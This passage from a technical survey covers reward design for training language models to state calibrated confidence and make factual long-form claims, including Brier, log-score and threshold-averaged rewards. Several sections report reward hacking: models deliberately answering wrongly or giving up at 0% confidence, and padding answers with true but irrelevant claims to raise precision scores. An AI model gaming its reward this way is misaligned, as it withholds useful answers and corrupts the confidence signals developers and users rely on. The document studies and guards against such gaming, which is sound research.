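The rows for other question sets show results for the model trained on HotpotQA. The untrained model had a calibration error of 0.40 on those sets. Training with the correctness reward increased that error, while RLCR roughly halved it, though an average gap of 21 percentage points is still large. On unfamiliar questions, the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers also often added up to more than 100%.

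Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. Asking the correctness-only model for the same analysis reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model still had an error of 0.09 when told to skip the analysis.

A separate classifier, trained to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right, did nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA (an error of 0.07) and was better at ranking on maths (0.78). RLCR's advantage was clearest in ranking on the other question sets (0.68 against 0.58), and RLCR needs only one model.

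Damani and colleagues also tried Rewarding Doubt's approach on the correctness-only model, training just its analysis and confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but ranking reached only 0.53. They suspect that the earlier training had left a poor starting point, and that learning to answer and learning to judge the answer help each other. Rewarding Doubt achieved much better ranking on TriviaQA starting from an ordinary instruction-tuned model, which fits the first explanation, though the tasks also differ.

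With k = 1, a model never gains by abstaining. Even with a 1% chance of being right, its best output is a guess with a stated confidence of 1%. Under RLCR, whoever reads the confidence therefore decides which answers to withhold.

### When training finds the loophole

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, by Tan, Lin and colleagues, calls it "confidence reward hacking" when a model answers wrongly or abstains so that its low confidence looks accurate. They tested several rewards, including the Brier version with k = 1 and k = 2 (Brier-1 and Brier-2) and correctness plus the log score at full weight (Log-1). The table shows the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random from each question.

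| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Log score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Log-1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier-2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier-1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |

The results closely match the algebra. Brier-1 matches the correctness reward to within a point. Brier-2 loses 16% of the right answers on easy questions and 54% on hard ones, where q is more often below 0.5. Log-1, with its higher threshold of 0.65, loses more at every difficulty level. When Tan and colleagues cut the weight on the log score to about 0.19 and set a minimum confidence of 1/202, accuracy returned to 62.7%, 42.0% and 20.9%.

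At the end of the Brier-2 run, the model gave up on some questions but not others. For one question, all eight sampled answers named the same production company with 60% or 70% confidence. For another, six of the eight were variants of "Unknown" with 0% confidence, and the other two gave a specific answer with 60% and 70% confidence. For a third, all eight gave up.

A reward with a loophole doesn't always lead to hacking. On BigMath, a set of maths problems, Brier-2 stayed within half a point of the correctness reward, even on hard problems that the model got right only a third of the time. But on DeepMath-103K, another maths set, Brier-2 and Log-1 both drove the same model's accuracy to zero. Damani and colleagues trained a log-score version of RLCR that reached 59.5% on HotpotQA with no sign of collapse, but that test left both relevant paragraphs in place, so it could have missed a model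 that gives up only when they are absent. Their log-score version gave up almost every time in a toy task about predicting random draws.

Training may not reach the mathematically optimal policy. In a few runs, including one with Brier-1, Qwen 2.5's average confidence stayed near 10% for hundreds of steps while its accuracy improved. The model's written analysis often expressed high confidence even when it reported a 10, so Tan and colleagues suspect that it was treating the 0-to-100 scale as 0 to 10. Most repeat runs did not have this problem.

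### Hacking or abstention?

Tan and colleagues count every abstention as a wrong answer, so "Unknown, 0%" appears in their tables as a failure. For someone trying to reduce hallucination, it may be the desired response. They also measured how often their other models abstained, using a language model as judge, which makes it possible to separate abstentions from false answers. These are the figures for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 on the hard questions from the same dataset:

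| Reward | Right | Abstained | Wrong answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.4% | 26.6% | 62.0% |
| Correctness only | 21.3% | 6.0% | 72.7% |
| Brier-1 | 18.9% | 25.1% | 56.1% |
| Brier-2 | 13.8% | 52.6% | 33.6% |
| Log-1 | 10.5% | 66.4% | 23.1% |

Compared with the correctness reward, Brier-2 reduced false answers by 39 points and right answers by 7.5 points. This is a net benefit if an error does at least a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good.

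With weight k, an honest attempt has a higher expected reward than giving up when q is above 1 − 1/k. This is exactly the confidence threshold set by an error penalty of λ = k − 1 in the previous section's rewards. Brier-2 therefore has the same threshold as TruthRL's reward, 0.5, but also rewards accurate confidence on the questions the model answers. A designer who wants a threshold of 0.75 can set k = 4.

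It is still risky to get abstention by accident in this way. "Unknown" at 0% earns the same reward as an invented name at 0%, so nothing ensures that the model gives up in a form the user will recognise. Tan and colleagues also warn that overall accuracy may rise during training while the model gives up on some questions, so the developer might not notice.

Brier-1 barely changed the abstention rate on hard questions, although in theory abstaining never earns more on average than answering. A likely reason is that the incentive to guess is weak. With a 10% chance of being right, an attempt earns 0.1 on average under the correctness reward but only 0.01 under Brier-1.

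### Does stated confidence measure correctness?

All these rewards treat c as an estimate of q. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that the confidence models report is closer to a readiness to stand by the answer. In the experiment, eight models answered questions and stated their confidence. Each model then saw its own answer again and chose whether to show it to an imaginary user or replace it with "I don't know". The models did not know about this choice when they stated their confidence. On the ranking measure, stated confidence predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness, by 0.16 on average.

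A gap of that size could arise even if confidence tracked only correctness. A perfectly calibrated model might have confidences spread evenly between 0 and 1 and commit to an answer whenever its confidence exceeds 0.5. Its confidence would then predict the choice perfectly, with a ranking of 1. It would predict correctness with a ranking of only 0.83, a gap of 0.17, because many answers held with 60% confidence are wrong.

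Kumaran recognises this problem and offers a stricter test, which removes from a model's stated confidence whatever its probabilities for the answer options could already predict. In four models answering without step-by-step reasoning, the remainder still predicted whether the model would commit to an answer (a median ranking score of 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). This is better evidence, provided those probabilities capture nearly all the information the model has about whether it is right. They seem to capture less of it in reasoning models, where stated confidence predicted correctness better than the probabilities did in four of seven comparisons.

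Activations from one model, Gemma 4, support the same conclusion. Kumaran read them just after the model answered, before it was told it could abstain. A probe on these activations predicted whether the model would later abstain with a ranking score of 0.94, but predicted whether its answer was correct with a score of only 0.66.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a further reason for caution. Raw stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.086 with measures taken from the models' behaviour and internal activations, and it was not robust to small changes in the prompt.

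If Kumaran is right, a user who reads "90%" as the chance that an answer is correct learns more about whether the model would stand by the answer than about whether it is correct. The figure may still carry some information about correctness. Kumaran suggests that current training may reward confident or cautious behaviour without tying it closely to the truth, and calls for objectives that tie it more closely.

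Rewarding Doubt and RLCR are objectives of that kind, since their rewards compare the stated number with whether the answer was right. Ranking rose from 0.59 to 0.86 with Rewarding Doubt and was 0.69 instead of 0.50 with RLCR, so training can bring stated confidence closer to correctness. Kumaran did not train any models, so the experiments do not show whether a scoring rule would also weaken the link to commitment. Running the same two-stage test on a model before and after RLCR would help answer this.

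## How a distribution over tolerated error becomes a reward

A single error penalty suits users who all tolerate the same risk, but tolerance varies. Someone looking for ideas may want any answer with a 20% chance of being right, while a pharmacist checking a dose may want nothing below 99%. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a reward that covers both. The model states its confidence once, and its reward is a weighted average of what its answer would have earned from users with many different confidence thresholds. The designer chooses the weight for each threshold, and these weights determine the reward formula.

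The team, mostly from ByteDance's AI research group Seed, also tried stating a randomly drawn threshold in each training prompt, but this failed, as described in the section on training algorithms.

### Averaging over users

For a user with threshold t, Wu and colleagues give +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining. An answer with probability q of being right earns 2q − 1 on average, so answering beats abstaining exactly when q is above t. An error penalty of λ = t/(1 − t) sets the same threshold, but it reaches 99 points at t = 0.99, whereas Wu and colleagues' rewards always lie between −1 and 1.

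The model never sees t. It writes an answer and a confidence c, and a fixed rule shows the answer to every user whose threshold is at most c. Everyone else gets "I don't know". Let U(c) be the share of users who see the answer. Each of them contributes 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, while the others contribute 2t − 1 either way. Therefore

reward if right − reward if wrong = 2U(c)

The model earns the highest expected reward by reporting q, provided the distribution of thresholds puts some weight on every part of the range. Suppose the model raises its confidence slightly above c. This affects only the users whose thresholds lie just above c. They now see the answer, which earns 2q − 1 on average, instead of an abstention, which earned 2c − 1. The change per user is 2(q − c), which is a gain while c is below q and a loss once c is above it. If all users had the same threshold, the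 reward would depend only on whether c was above or below that threshold, and the scheme would reduce to the three-outcome reward.

### Equal weight on every threshold

With a uniform distribution, every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally common, so a share c of users see the answer. The rest contribute the integral of 2t − 1 from c to 1, which is c − c². This gives

reward if right = c + (c − c²) = 2c − c²

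reward if wrong = −c + (c − c²) = −c²

When c = 0.8, the answer reaches 80% of users, who together contribute 0.8 if it is right and −0.8 if it is wrong. The other 20% have an average threshold of 0.9, so each abstention earns 0.8 on average, and together they contribute 0.16. The total reward is therefore 0.96 for a right answer and −0.64 for a wrong one.

Since 2c − c² equals 1 − (1 − c)², this is RLCR's reward from the previous section, which adds correctness and the Brier score with a weight of 1 on each. Here the weight follows from the derivation, so it needs no tuning.

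A uniform distribution of thresholds is also an assumption about how much users mind errors. Under this assumption, if a right answer earns 1 point, half of users would deduct less than 1 point for an error, a quarter more than 3, a tenth more than 9, and one in a hundred more than 99.

### More weight on the extremes

Wu and colleagues also tried a distribution that favours very tolerant and very strict users. The Beta distributions are a family on the range from 0 to 1, with a density proportional to t^(a−1) × (1 − t)^(b−1). Setting a = b = 1 gives the uniform distribution, and a = b = 0 gives

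density proportional to 1 / (t(1 − t))

This density is about 25 times as high at t = 0.01 or 0.99 as at 0.5. Wu and colleagues wanted to emphasise a "test-taker" mode near 0, where the model should attempt everything, and a "fully honest" mode near 1, where it should show only what it is sure of. The density also gives the same weight to values of the error penalty λ between 1 and 10 as to those between 10 and 100, which makes it a sensible starting point for a designer who doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the harm an error does.

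But there is no end to these tenfold steps in either direction, so the total weight is infinite and Beta(0,0) is not a true probability distribution. Wu and colleagues therefore keep only thresholds between a small number ε and 1 − ε. Let L = ln((1 − ε)/ε). The density that integrates to 1 is then 1/(2L × t(1 − t)), and integrating it gives

share of users who see the answer = 1/2 + ln(c/(1 − c)) / (2L)

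contribution of the others = ln( c(1 − c) / (ε(1 − ε)) ) / (2L)

Adding the two for a right answer, and subtracting the first from the second for a wrong one, leaves

reward if right = ln(c/ε) / L

reward if wrong = ln((1 − c)/(1 − ε)) / L

This is a log score with a bonus for being right. With ε = 0.01 and c = 0.8, about 65.1% of users see the answer and the others contribute 0.303, so a right answer gets a reward of 0.954 and a wrong one gets −0.348. Both formulas give the same figures. The formula treats a confidence below ε as ε and one above 1 − ε as 1 − ε.

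With a smaller ε, more users have thresholds near the two ends and fewer have them in the middle. With ε at one in a million, a right answer at 80% confidence earns 0.98 and a wrong one loses only 0.12, which is close to the plain correctness reward. The reward would then do little to train the model to distinguish 60% from 80% confidence.

### The points at stake

The same distribution can produce quite different rewards, depending on how many points are at stake for each user. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, also averaged over uniform thresholds but kept the original scale, on which a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs t/(1 − t). On that scale

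reward if right = c

reward if wrong = c + ln(1 − c)

The gap between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer is now 2 points for a user with t = 0.5 and 100 points for one with t = 0.99, whereas on the bounded scale it is 2 points for everyone. The strictest users therefore have far more influence on the average, and the loss for a confident error has no limit. Each cell below gives the reward for a right answer, then for a wrong one.

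| Stated confidence | Uniform, bounded scale | Beta(0,0) with ε = 0.01, bounded scale | Uniform, original scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.19 / −0.01 | 0.50 / −0.02 | 0.10 / −0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 / −0.25 | 0.85 / −0.15 | 0.50 / −0.19 |
| 0.80 | 0.96 / −0.64 | 0.95 / −0.35 | 0.80 / −0.81 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 / −0.90 | 0.99 / −0.65 | 0.95 / −2.05 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 / −0.98 | 1.00 / −1.00 | 0.99 / −3.62 |

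Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues used their formula to evaluate models, not to train them. A model that always states 0% confidence would score zero, and all twelve models scored below that on the factual questions of SimpleQA. Llama 3.3 and Mistral's medium-sized model had almost the same calibration error (68.1% and 68.8%), but Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral −1.26, because more of Llama's wrong answers came with nearly 100% confidence. Rescaling Llama's confidences to match its accuracy on held-out questions raised its score to 0.02. The rescaled confidences were safe to act on, but hardly more useful than always abstaining.

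### Which rewards are safe

In the previous section, some rewards led models to fail on purpose and report 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, by Tan and colleagues, proves that no average over thresholds has this loophole. It starts from the original scale and gives each threshold a weight w(t), which can be any continuous function that is never negative and has a finite total below every c:

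reward if right = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt

reward if wrong = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt

The proof that honest reporting maximizes the expected reward is the same as before. If the model raises its confidence c slightly, its expected reward changes at the rate w(c) × (q − c)/(1 − c), which is positive when c is below q and negative when c is above it. The model also gains nothing by answering wrong on purpose. Both rewards start at 0 when c = 0, and as c increases, the reward for a right answer can only rise and the reward for a wrong one can only fall, so a right answer never gets a lower reward than a wrong one at the same confidence. If w(t) is positive everywhere, q is the only best report, and a better chance of being right always raises the expected reward.

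The converse is more surprising. Take any smooth pair of rewards, f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one, under which honest reporting is optimal. The average reward q × f(c) + (1 − q) × g(c) must then be flat at c = q, so

g′(c) = −f′(c) × c/(1 − c)

Writing w for f′ gives the two integrals above, plus the values of f and g when c is close to 0. Every reward that encourages both honesty and effort is therefore an average over thresholds plus these two constants, and the constant for a right answer must be at least as large as the one for a wrong answer. A designer who picks such a formula for mathematical convenience also chooses how to weight users, perhaps without noticing.

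The theorem also shows where the unsafe rewards go wrong:

| Reward | Weight w(t) | Starting value if right | Starting value if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Correctness + Brier score, weight 1 | 2(1 − t) | 0 | 0 |
| Correctness + Brier score, weight 2 | 4(1 − t) | −1 | 0 |
| Correctness + log score, weight 1 | 1/t | no finite value | 0 |

With the doubled Brier score, the two starting values are in the wrong order. With the log score, the total weight near t = 0 is infinite. Tan and colleagues' safe version of the log score avoids this by excluding the lowest confidences. Apart from a negligible constant, it is the same reward as the truncated Beta(0,0) with ε = 1/203.

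Much of this theory is decades old. Tan and colleagues trace the form of the two integrals to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill in *Psychometrika*, which also contains a truncated log score. They credit Savage (1971) with other ways of writing such scores and Schervish (1989) with a more general version of the theory. Those results are about honest reporting. Shuford and colleagues also considered a constant bonus for including the correct answer among several options. Tan and colleagues let the bonus vary with confidence and work out when nothing can be gained by failing deliberately.

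### Leaning towards tolerant or strict users

Even when honesty is optimal, an overstatement and an understatement of the same size may reduce the expected reward by different amounts. If q is 0.6 and the model states 0.8, the answer reaches users with thresholds between 0.6 and 0.8, who would have been better off without it. If it states 0.4, users with thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6 don't get an answer they would have wanted. Under uniform thresholds on the bounded scale, both errors reduce the expected reward by 0.04. Adding strict users makes the reduction from the overstatement larger, and adding tolerant users does the same for the understatement.

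Tan and colleagues arranged rewards by this asymmetry, from overconfident to underconfident. On the bounded scale, each reward corresponds to a density of thresholds. A density proportional to 1/(1 + 4t) gives more weight to tolerant users, and at q = 0.6 the penalty is 0.020 for stating 0.8 and 0.028 for stating 0.4. A density proportional to 1/(1 − t) gives more weight to strict users and produces the *BAS* formula, whose penalties for the same statements are 0.077 and 0.038. The correctness reward is the overconfident extreme because it penalises no misstatement.

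The table shows by how many percentage points average confidence exceeded accuracy after training. Negative numbers mean underconfidence. The first four columns are for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and the last is for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3. "Reduced" marks the version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed.

| Density of thresholds | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA | HotpotQA, reduced | HotpotQA, reduced (Qwen 3) |
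|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 31.7 | 56.8 | 33.5 | 54.7 | 37.7 |
| 1/(1 + 1000t) | 18.3 | 8.2 | 33.1 | 22.9 | 33.3 |
| 1/(1 + 4t) | 3.8 | 1.4 | 13.2 | 1.3 | 21.0 |
| 1/(1 + t) | 1.5 | −3.0 | 15.6 | 11.5 | 14.0 |
| Uniform | 2.4 | −0.8 | 12.3 | 6.1 | 15.2 |
| 1/(1 + (1 − t)) | 1.9 | 1.5 | 11.8 | 7.8 | 14.0 |
| 1/(1 + 4(1 − t)) | −4.2 | −3.6 | 10.9 | 5.7 | 16.3 |
| 1/(1 − t) | 0.5 | −2.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 17.7 |

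The top two rows clearly show the most overconfidence, as the theory predicts. The order of the lower rows is much less reliable. On the reduced HotpotQA, Qwen 2.5 was least overconfident with a density that favours tolerant users. Qwen 3 was more overconfident with the strictest density than with the uniform one.

Tan and colleagues suggest that a model unsure of its own q has an incentive to err in the direction that is penalized less. This explanation is incomplete, because the average reward is linear in q. A model that assigns equal probability to q being 0.5 or 0.7 therefore does best by reporting 0.6 under every reward in the table except correctness alone. The asymmetry can matter if the stated confidence varies from one sample to the next, or if training stops before it has settled. The 1/(1 + 1000t) row is consistent with the second possibility. Qwen 2.5 was heavily overconfident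 before training, and at 90% confidence this reward lowers the stated confidence only about a tenth as strongly as the uniform one does.

Averages near zero can also result from large errors in opposite directions. Under the uniform density, Qwen 2.5 was underconfident by 9.2 points on easy BigMath problems and overconfident by 19.3 points on hard ones. Under the strictest density, the figures were 10.1 and 16.7. The model's main weakness was that its confidence didn't fall far enough on hard problems, and changing the distribution did little to fix this.

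### Results on competition mathematics

Wu, Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on about 17,000 maths problems. They tested it on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. Calibration error and ranking mean the same as in the earlier tables, except that the researchers smoothed the calibration error so it doesn't depend on how they group the confidences.

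Their own measure, the signal-to-noise gain, describes how well confidence filters out wrong answers. At each threshold, it divides the number of right answers shown by the number of wrong ones shown. The researchers average both counts over all thresholds, compare the resulting ratio with the ratio when the model shows everything, and take the logarithm. An answer with confidence c passes a share c of the thresholds, so the definition simplifies to

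gain = ln( average confidence in right answers / average confidence in wrong answers )

A gain of 0 means that the model is equally confident in both. Each cell gives the result for 2024 and then for 2025.

| Training | Calibration error | Ranking | Gain | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.330 / 0.450 | 0.79 / 0.84 | 0.18 / 0.15 | 59.0% / 46.6% |
| Correctness only (PPO) | 0.223 / 0.301 | 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.21 / 0.21 | 70.5% / 60.8% |
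| Uniform thresholds (PPO) | 0.032 / 0.077 | 0.96 / 0.95 | 1.15 / 1.10 | 75.5% / 62.1% |
| Beta(0,0) thresholds (GRPO) | 0.075 / 0.084 | 0.89 / 0.90 | 1.32 / 1.35 | 70.1% / 63.8% |
| Correctness only, critic's estimate as confidence (PPO) | 0.070 / 0.042 | 0.91 / 0.94 | 1.05 / 1.11 | 70.2% / 62.7% |

Both threshold rewards made the model's confidence far more informative than the correctness reward did, without clearly reducing accuracy. The model was about three times as confident in its right answers as in its wrong ones after training with uniform thresholds, compared with about 1.2 times after training for correctness alone.

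The comparison between the two distributions is less secure because Wu, Liu and colleagues trained the Beta version with GRPO, which was more stable with that reward, and used PPO for everything else. The differences could come from the algorithm, the distribution or both. However, Tan and colleagues tested both rewards, since their safe log score is a truncated Beta(0,0), and they used the same algorithm throughout for each model. Ranking was 0.03 to 0.04 lower with the log score than with uniform thresholds for Qwen 2.5 on DeepMath and both versions of HotpotQA, and for Qwen 3 on the reduced version of HotpotQA. The Beta version's weaker ranking is therefore probably due to the distribution.

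The Beta version's higher gain is harder to interpret. Wu, Liu and colleagues take it to mean that this version most reduces hallucination for users who tolerate little error, but the gain weights every threshold equally and would not change if all of a model's confidences were halved. The Beta version apparently gives more extreme confidences, which widens the ratio between right and wrong answers even though it sorts them less accurately.

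BeyondAIME is a set of 100 harder problems. The fourth column of the next table shows how often the model, at a threshold of 0.5, either showed a right answer or withheld a wrong one.

| Model | Calibration error | Ranking | Right decision at 0.5 | Gain | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen 3 | 0.632 | 0.72 | 33.8% | 0.08 | 29.1% |
| Correctness only | 0.560 | 0.79 | 38.8% | 0.10 | 36.1% |
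| Uniform thresholds | 0.177 | 0.90 | 78.2% | 0.80 | 39.5% |
| Beta(0,0) thresholds | 0.174 | 0.85 | 77.1% | 1.10 | 36.4% |
| Critic's estimate | 0.061 | 0.88 | 79.7% | 1.20 | 38.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.160 | 0.71 | 71.8% | 0.21 | 68.0% |

The 4-billion-parameter model was much better than GPT-5 at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, though it solved far fewer problems. Its calibration error with uniform thresholds was slightly higher than GPT-5's. GPT-5 had no special training for this test and was only asked to state its confidence. The result shows that a small model can learn to judge its own maths answers, but it isn't necessarily the better choice for someone who needs the problems solved.

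Wu, Liu and colleagues also tested whether, at any threshold t a user sets, more than a share t of the answers shown are right and less than a share t of the withheld answers are. On BeyondAIME, the model trained with uniform thresholds nearly met both conditions, as did the critic. At strict thresholds, other models' answers were right less often than the user required.

The critic is PPO's second network, which predicts reward. If the reward depends only on correctness, the critic in effect predicts the probability that the answer is right. It is trained to minimise squared error, which is again the Brier score, so its objective is the same as that of a stated confidence under uniform thresholds. Wu, Liu and colleagues read the critic's estimate at the end of each answer. This requires no change to the reward, and on BeyondAIME it gave the lowest calibration error and the highest gain.

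Developers normally discard the critic after training, so to use it they would have to keep it and run it alongside the model. The model's own text would remain as overconfident as before, since only the critic has learned the probability. The critic also transferred less well to factual questions than stated confidence did.

### Who should choose the distribution

None of these teams measured how much error real users tolerate. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues propose uniform thresholds as a general default and a different weighting for safety-critical uses, while Wu, Liu and colleagues chose the Beta distribution to emphasise the two extremes. These choices are reasonable starting points, but they are untested assumptions about users.

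The choice of distribution matters less than the choice of a fixed error penalty. A model trained with λ = 9 withholds its less certain answers from every user. A model that states its confidence can serve both cautious and tolerant users without retraining. If the model could learn to report q exactly, every distribution that covers the whole range would produce the same behaviour. In practice, the distribution affects where the model's stated confidence is most accurate and how much effort the model spends on difficult questions.

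The second effect is that a strict distribution weakens the incentive to learn from the problems the model finds hardest. When the model reports its confidence honestly, a small increase in q raises its average reward by 2U(q) times that increase, where U(q) is the share of users who would see the answer. Raising the chance of solving a hard problem from 20% to 30% would therefore add 0.2 points if everyone wanted every answer, 0.05 under uniform thresholds, and nothing if all users had thresholds above 0.5.

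This may explain one poor result for the strictest reward tested by Tan and colleagues. On DeepMath, Qwen 2.5's accuracy was 26.4% under that reward, compared with 40.6% under uniform thresholds and 42.4% under the correctness reward. In the table's other four columns, the strictest reward lowered accuracy by less than 3 points relative to the correctness reward.

The developer of a general-purpose model therefore has good reason to train with a broad distribution and leave the final threshold to whoever deploys the model, who usually knows more about how serious an error would be. A hospital can require 95% confidence before the system shows a drug dose, while a brainstorming tool can show everything. Users could then choose a stricter threshold, but the hospital shouldn't let them choose a laxer one, because the patient would suffer the consequences. If a model has only one use and the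 deployer knows how serious its errors would be, it makes sense to put more weight on the relevant thresholds during training too.

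## Scoring long answers claim by claim

A single confidence score, such as 80%, suits an answer that is right or wrong as a whole. But a biography might contain twenty claims, fifteen of them true, and a reader cannot tell from one score which five to distrust. Researchers who train models to write long answers therefore usually split each answer into claims, check every claim, and combine the verdicts into one reward. How they combine the verdicts matters because a model can also avoid false claims by saying very little, or by saying things that are true but useless.

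### Splitting, searching and judging

A language model first splits the answer into claims that each contain one piece of information. For example, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and won two Nobel Prizes" becomes two claims. A search engine or a copy of Wikipedia supplies passages about each claim, and a language model checks whether the passages support it. FActScore, which Kang and colleagues used to train their conservative reward model, is an early tool built for biographies. Much of the later work uses VeriScore, which covers more topics and extracts only claims that can be checked against evidence.

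Errors can enter at every step. For example, if the splitter lists one fact twice in different words, a model can get a higher reward by repeating itself. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, deals with this by grouping claims that mean the same thing and scoring only one claim from each group.

Retrieval may find no evidence, especially for obscure subjects. A checker that requires supporting evidence then marks true claims as false, while one that only looks for contradictions accepts fabricated ones.

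The judge can also be wrong or too lenient. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, got worse results with Google's Gemini Flash as judge than with the stricter GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, compared five training methods on the same tests. Changing the judge, the source of evidence or the number of claims expected of a full answer affected the scores more than any of the five methods did.

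Checking is also slow. The original VeriScore software takes about two minutes per answer, and reinforcement learning requires checking many thousands of answers. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) cut the time to under five seconds by checking claims in parallel, which used 32 high-end GPUs for the checking alone.

### Combining the verdicts

Suppose one answer makes ten claims, eight of them true, and another makes three, all true. An extra claim raises the expected reward only if its probability of being true is above the value in the last column of the table.

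| Rule | 8 true, 2 false | 3 true, 0 false | An extra claim pays if its chance of being true is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of claims that are true) | 0.8 | 1.0 | above the current precision |
| True minus false | 6 | 3 | above 0.5 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 1 | never high enough |

If S of an answer's T claims are true, its precision is S/T. Adding a claim with probability q of being true changes the expected precision to (S + q)/(T + 1), which is higher than S/T exactly when q is above S/T. A writer with three certain facts therefore lowers the expected precision by adding a fourth that is 95% likely, and the safest policy is to state only one certain fact.

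If the score is the number of true claims minus the number of false ones, a claim with probability q of being true adds 2q − 1 on average. This is the three-outcome reward with an error penalty of 1, applied to each claim separately. With a penalty of λ, the longer answer scores 8 − 2λ and the shorter one scores 3, so the shorter one scores higher when λ exceeds 2.5. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses a similar reward that gives 1 point for each true claim and subtracts a fixed amount ε for every claim, true or false. A claim then adds q − ε on average, so including it raises the expected score only when q exceeds ε.

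All-or-nothing scoring gives 1 point only if the answer contains no false claims. If errors are independent, each extra claim multiplies the chance of earning that point by the probability that the claim is true. With claims that are each 95% likely to be true, an answer with three claims earns the point 86% of the time and an answer with ten earns it 60% of the time, while an answer with no claims always earns it. The rule also doesn't discourage further errors after the first, since an answer with ten false claims scores the same as an answer with one.

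None of these rules depends on the question. Adding ten truisms to the longer answer would raise its precision to 0.9 and its true-minus-false score to 16, though all-or-nothing scoring would still give it 0. Replacing "in 1912" with the vaguer "in the early twentieth century" makes a claim more likely to be true, and so raises the expected reward under all three rules.

### Rewarding each statement where it stands

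*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes RLFH (reinforcement learning for hallucination), an early system that tried to prevent evasion by scoring how informative each claim was. The policy checks its own statements against Wikipedia, labels each as correct, hedged but correct, vague, hedged but wrong, or wrong, and rates its importance from 1 to 5. The reward penalizes important errors more than trivial ones. A second reward grows with the information in each sentence, but at a decreasing rate, so adding many statements earns little extra reward.

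RLFH also attaches each truth reward to the last token of the statement it scores, so PPO can discourage a false statement without discouraging the true one beside it. Rewarding each statement separately seems to help. Llama 3.1 8B's average FActScore over three test sets rose from 0.639 before training to 0.647 when trained with one reward for the whole answer, and to 0.686 when trained with a reward for each statement.

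The models also became more cautious. Qwen 2.5's false claims per biography fell from 23.1 to 15.5, but its true claims also fell from 20.9 to 17.5, and the share of requests it answered fell from 73% to 59%. Llama lost hardly any true claims.

The results depended heavily on which model judged the claims. When the researchers used DeepSeek-V2-Lite instead of Llama itself to judge Llama's claims, the number of true claims per biography fell from 17.6 to 5.7. Self-assessment avoided this drop and needs no second model, but Wen, Lou and colleagues warn that a model could start rating its own mistakes as correct.

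### True but beside the point

Chen and colleagues found an exploit that claim checking cannot catch. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, that details of his work were not readily available, and that it could say more about immigration law. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law, so both the precision and the number of true claims were high.

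Their reward therefore has three parts:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

F is the number of supported claims, T is the number of all claims, and λ and μ are weights (λ here is not the error penalty). The first part is precision with 1 added to the denominator. The researchers added the 1 to avoid dividing by zero, but Amatya and colleagues point out that it also weakens the incentive to be brief. When every claim is supported, an answer with one claim earns 0.50, one with three earns 0.75, and one with ten earns 0.91. The two example answers, with precisions of 0.8 and 1.0, score almost the same, at 0.73 and 0.75.

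The table shows averages over six test sets for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The last column is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
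| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The third row has the highest precision and more supported claims than either of the two rows around it, but the lowest preference rate, because the model added general statements with little bearing on the question. The relevance term removed most of this padding, but precision was 1.6 points lower than with a reward for precision alone. Chen and colleagues chose the version with the relevance term as their main model, so their main results don't use the detail term.

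Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce this method along with four others. Apart from two results on long answers, none of the five improved significantly on the untrained model in their common tests. Chen and colleagues' method lost about 18 points of accuracy on TruthfulQA. This is weak evidence against the method because the rerun used about a tenth of the original training, adjusted only a small set of added weights, and raised precision on biographies only from 35.8% to 36.9%.

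Amatya and colleagues make a more damaging criticism of the scoring, which is that long answers gain some of their reported precision from claims that are true but irrelevant. In the rerun, 36% of the biographies contained such claims. Removing irrelevant claims from the count lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that gave long answers.

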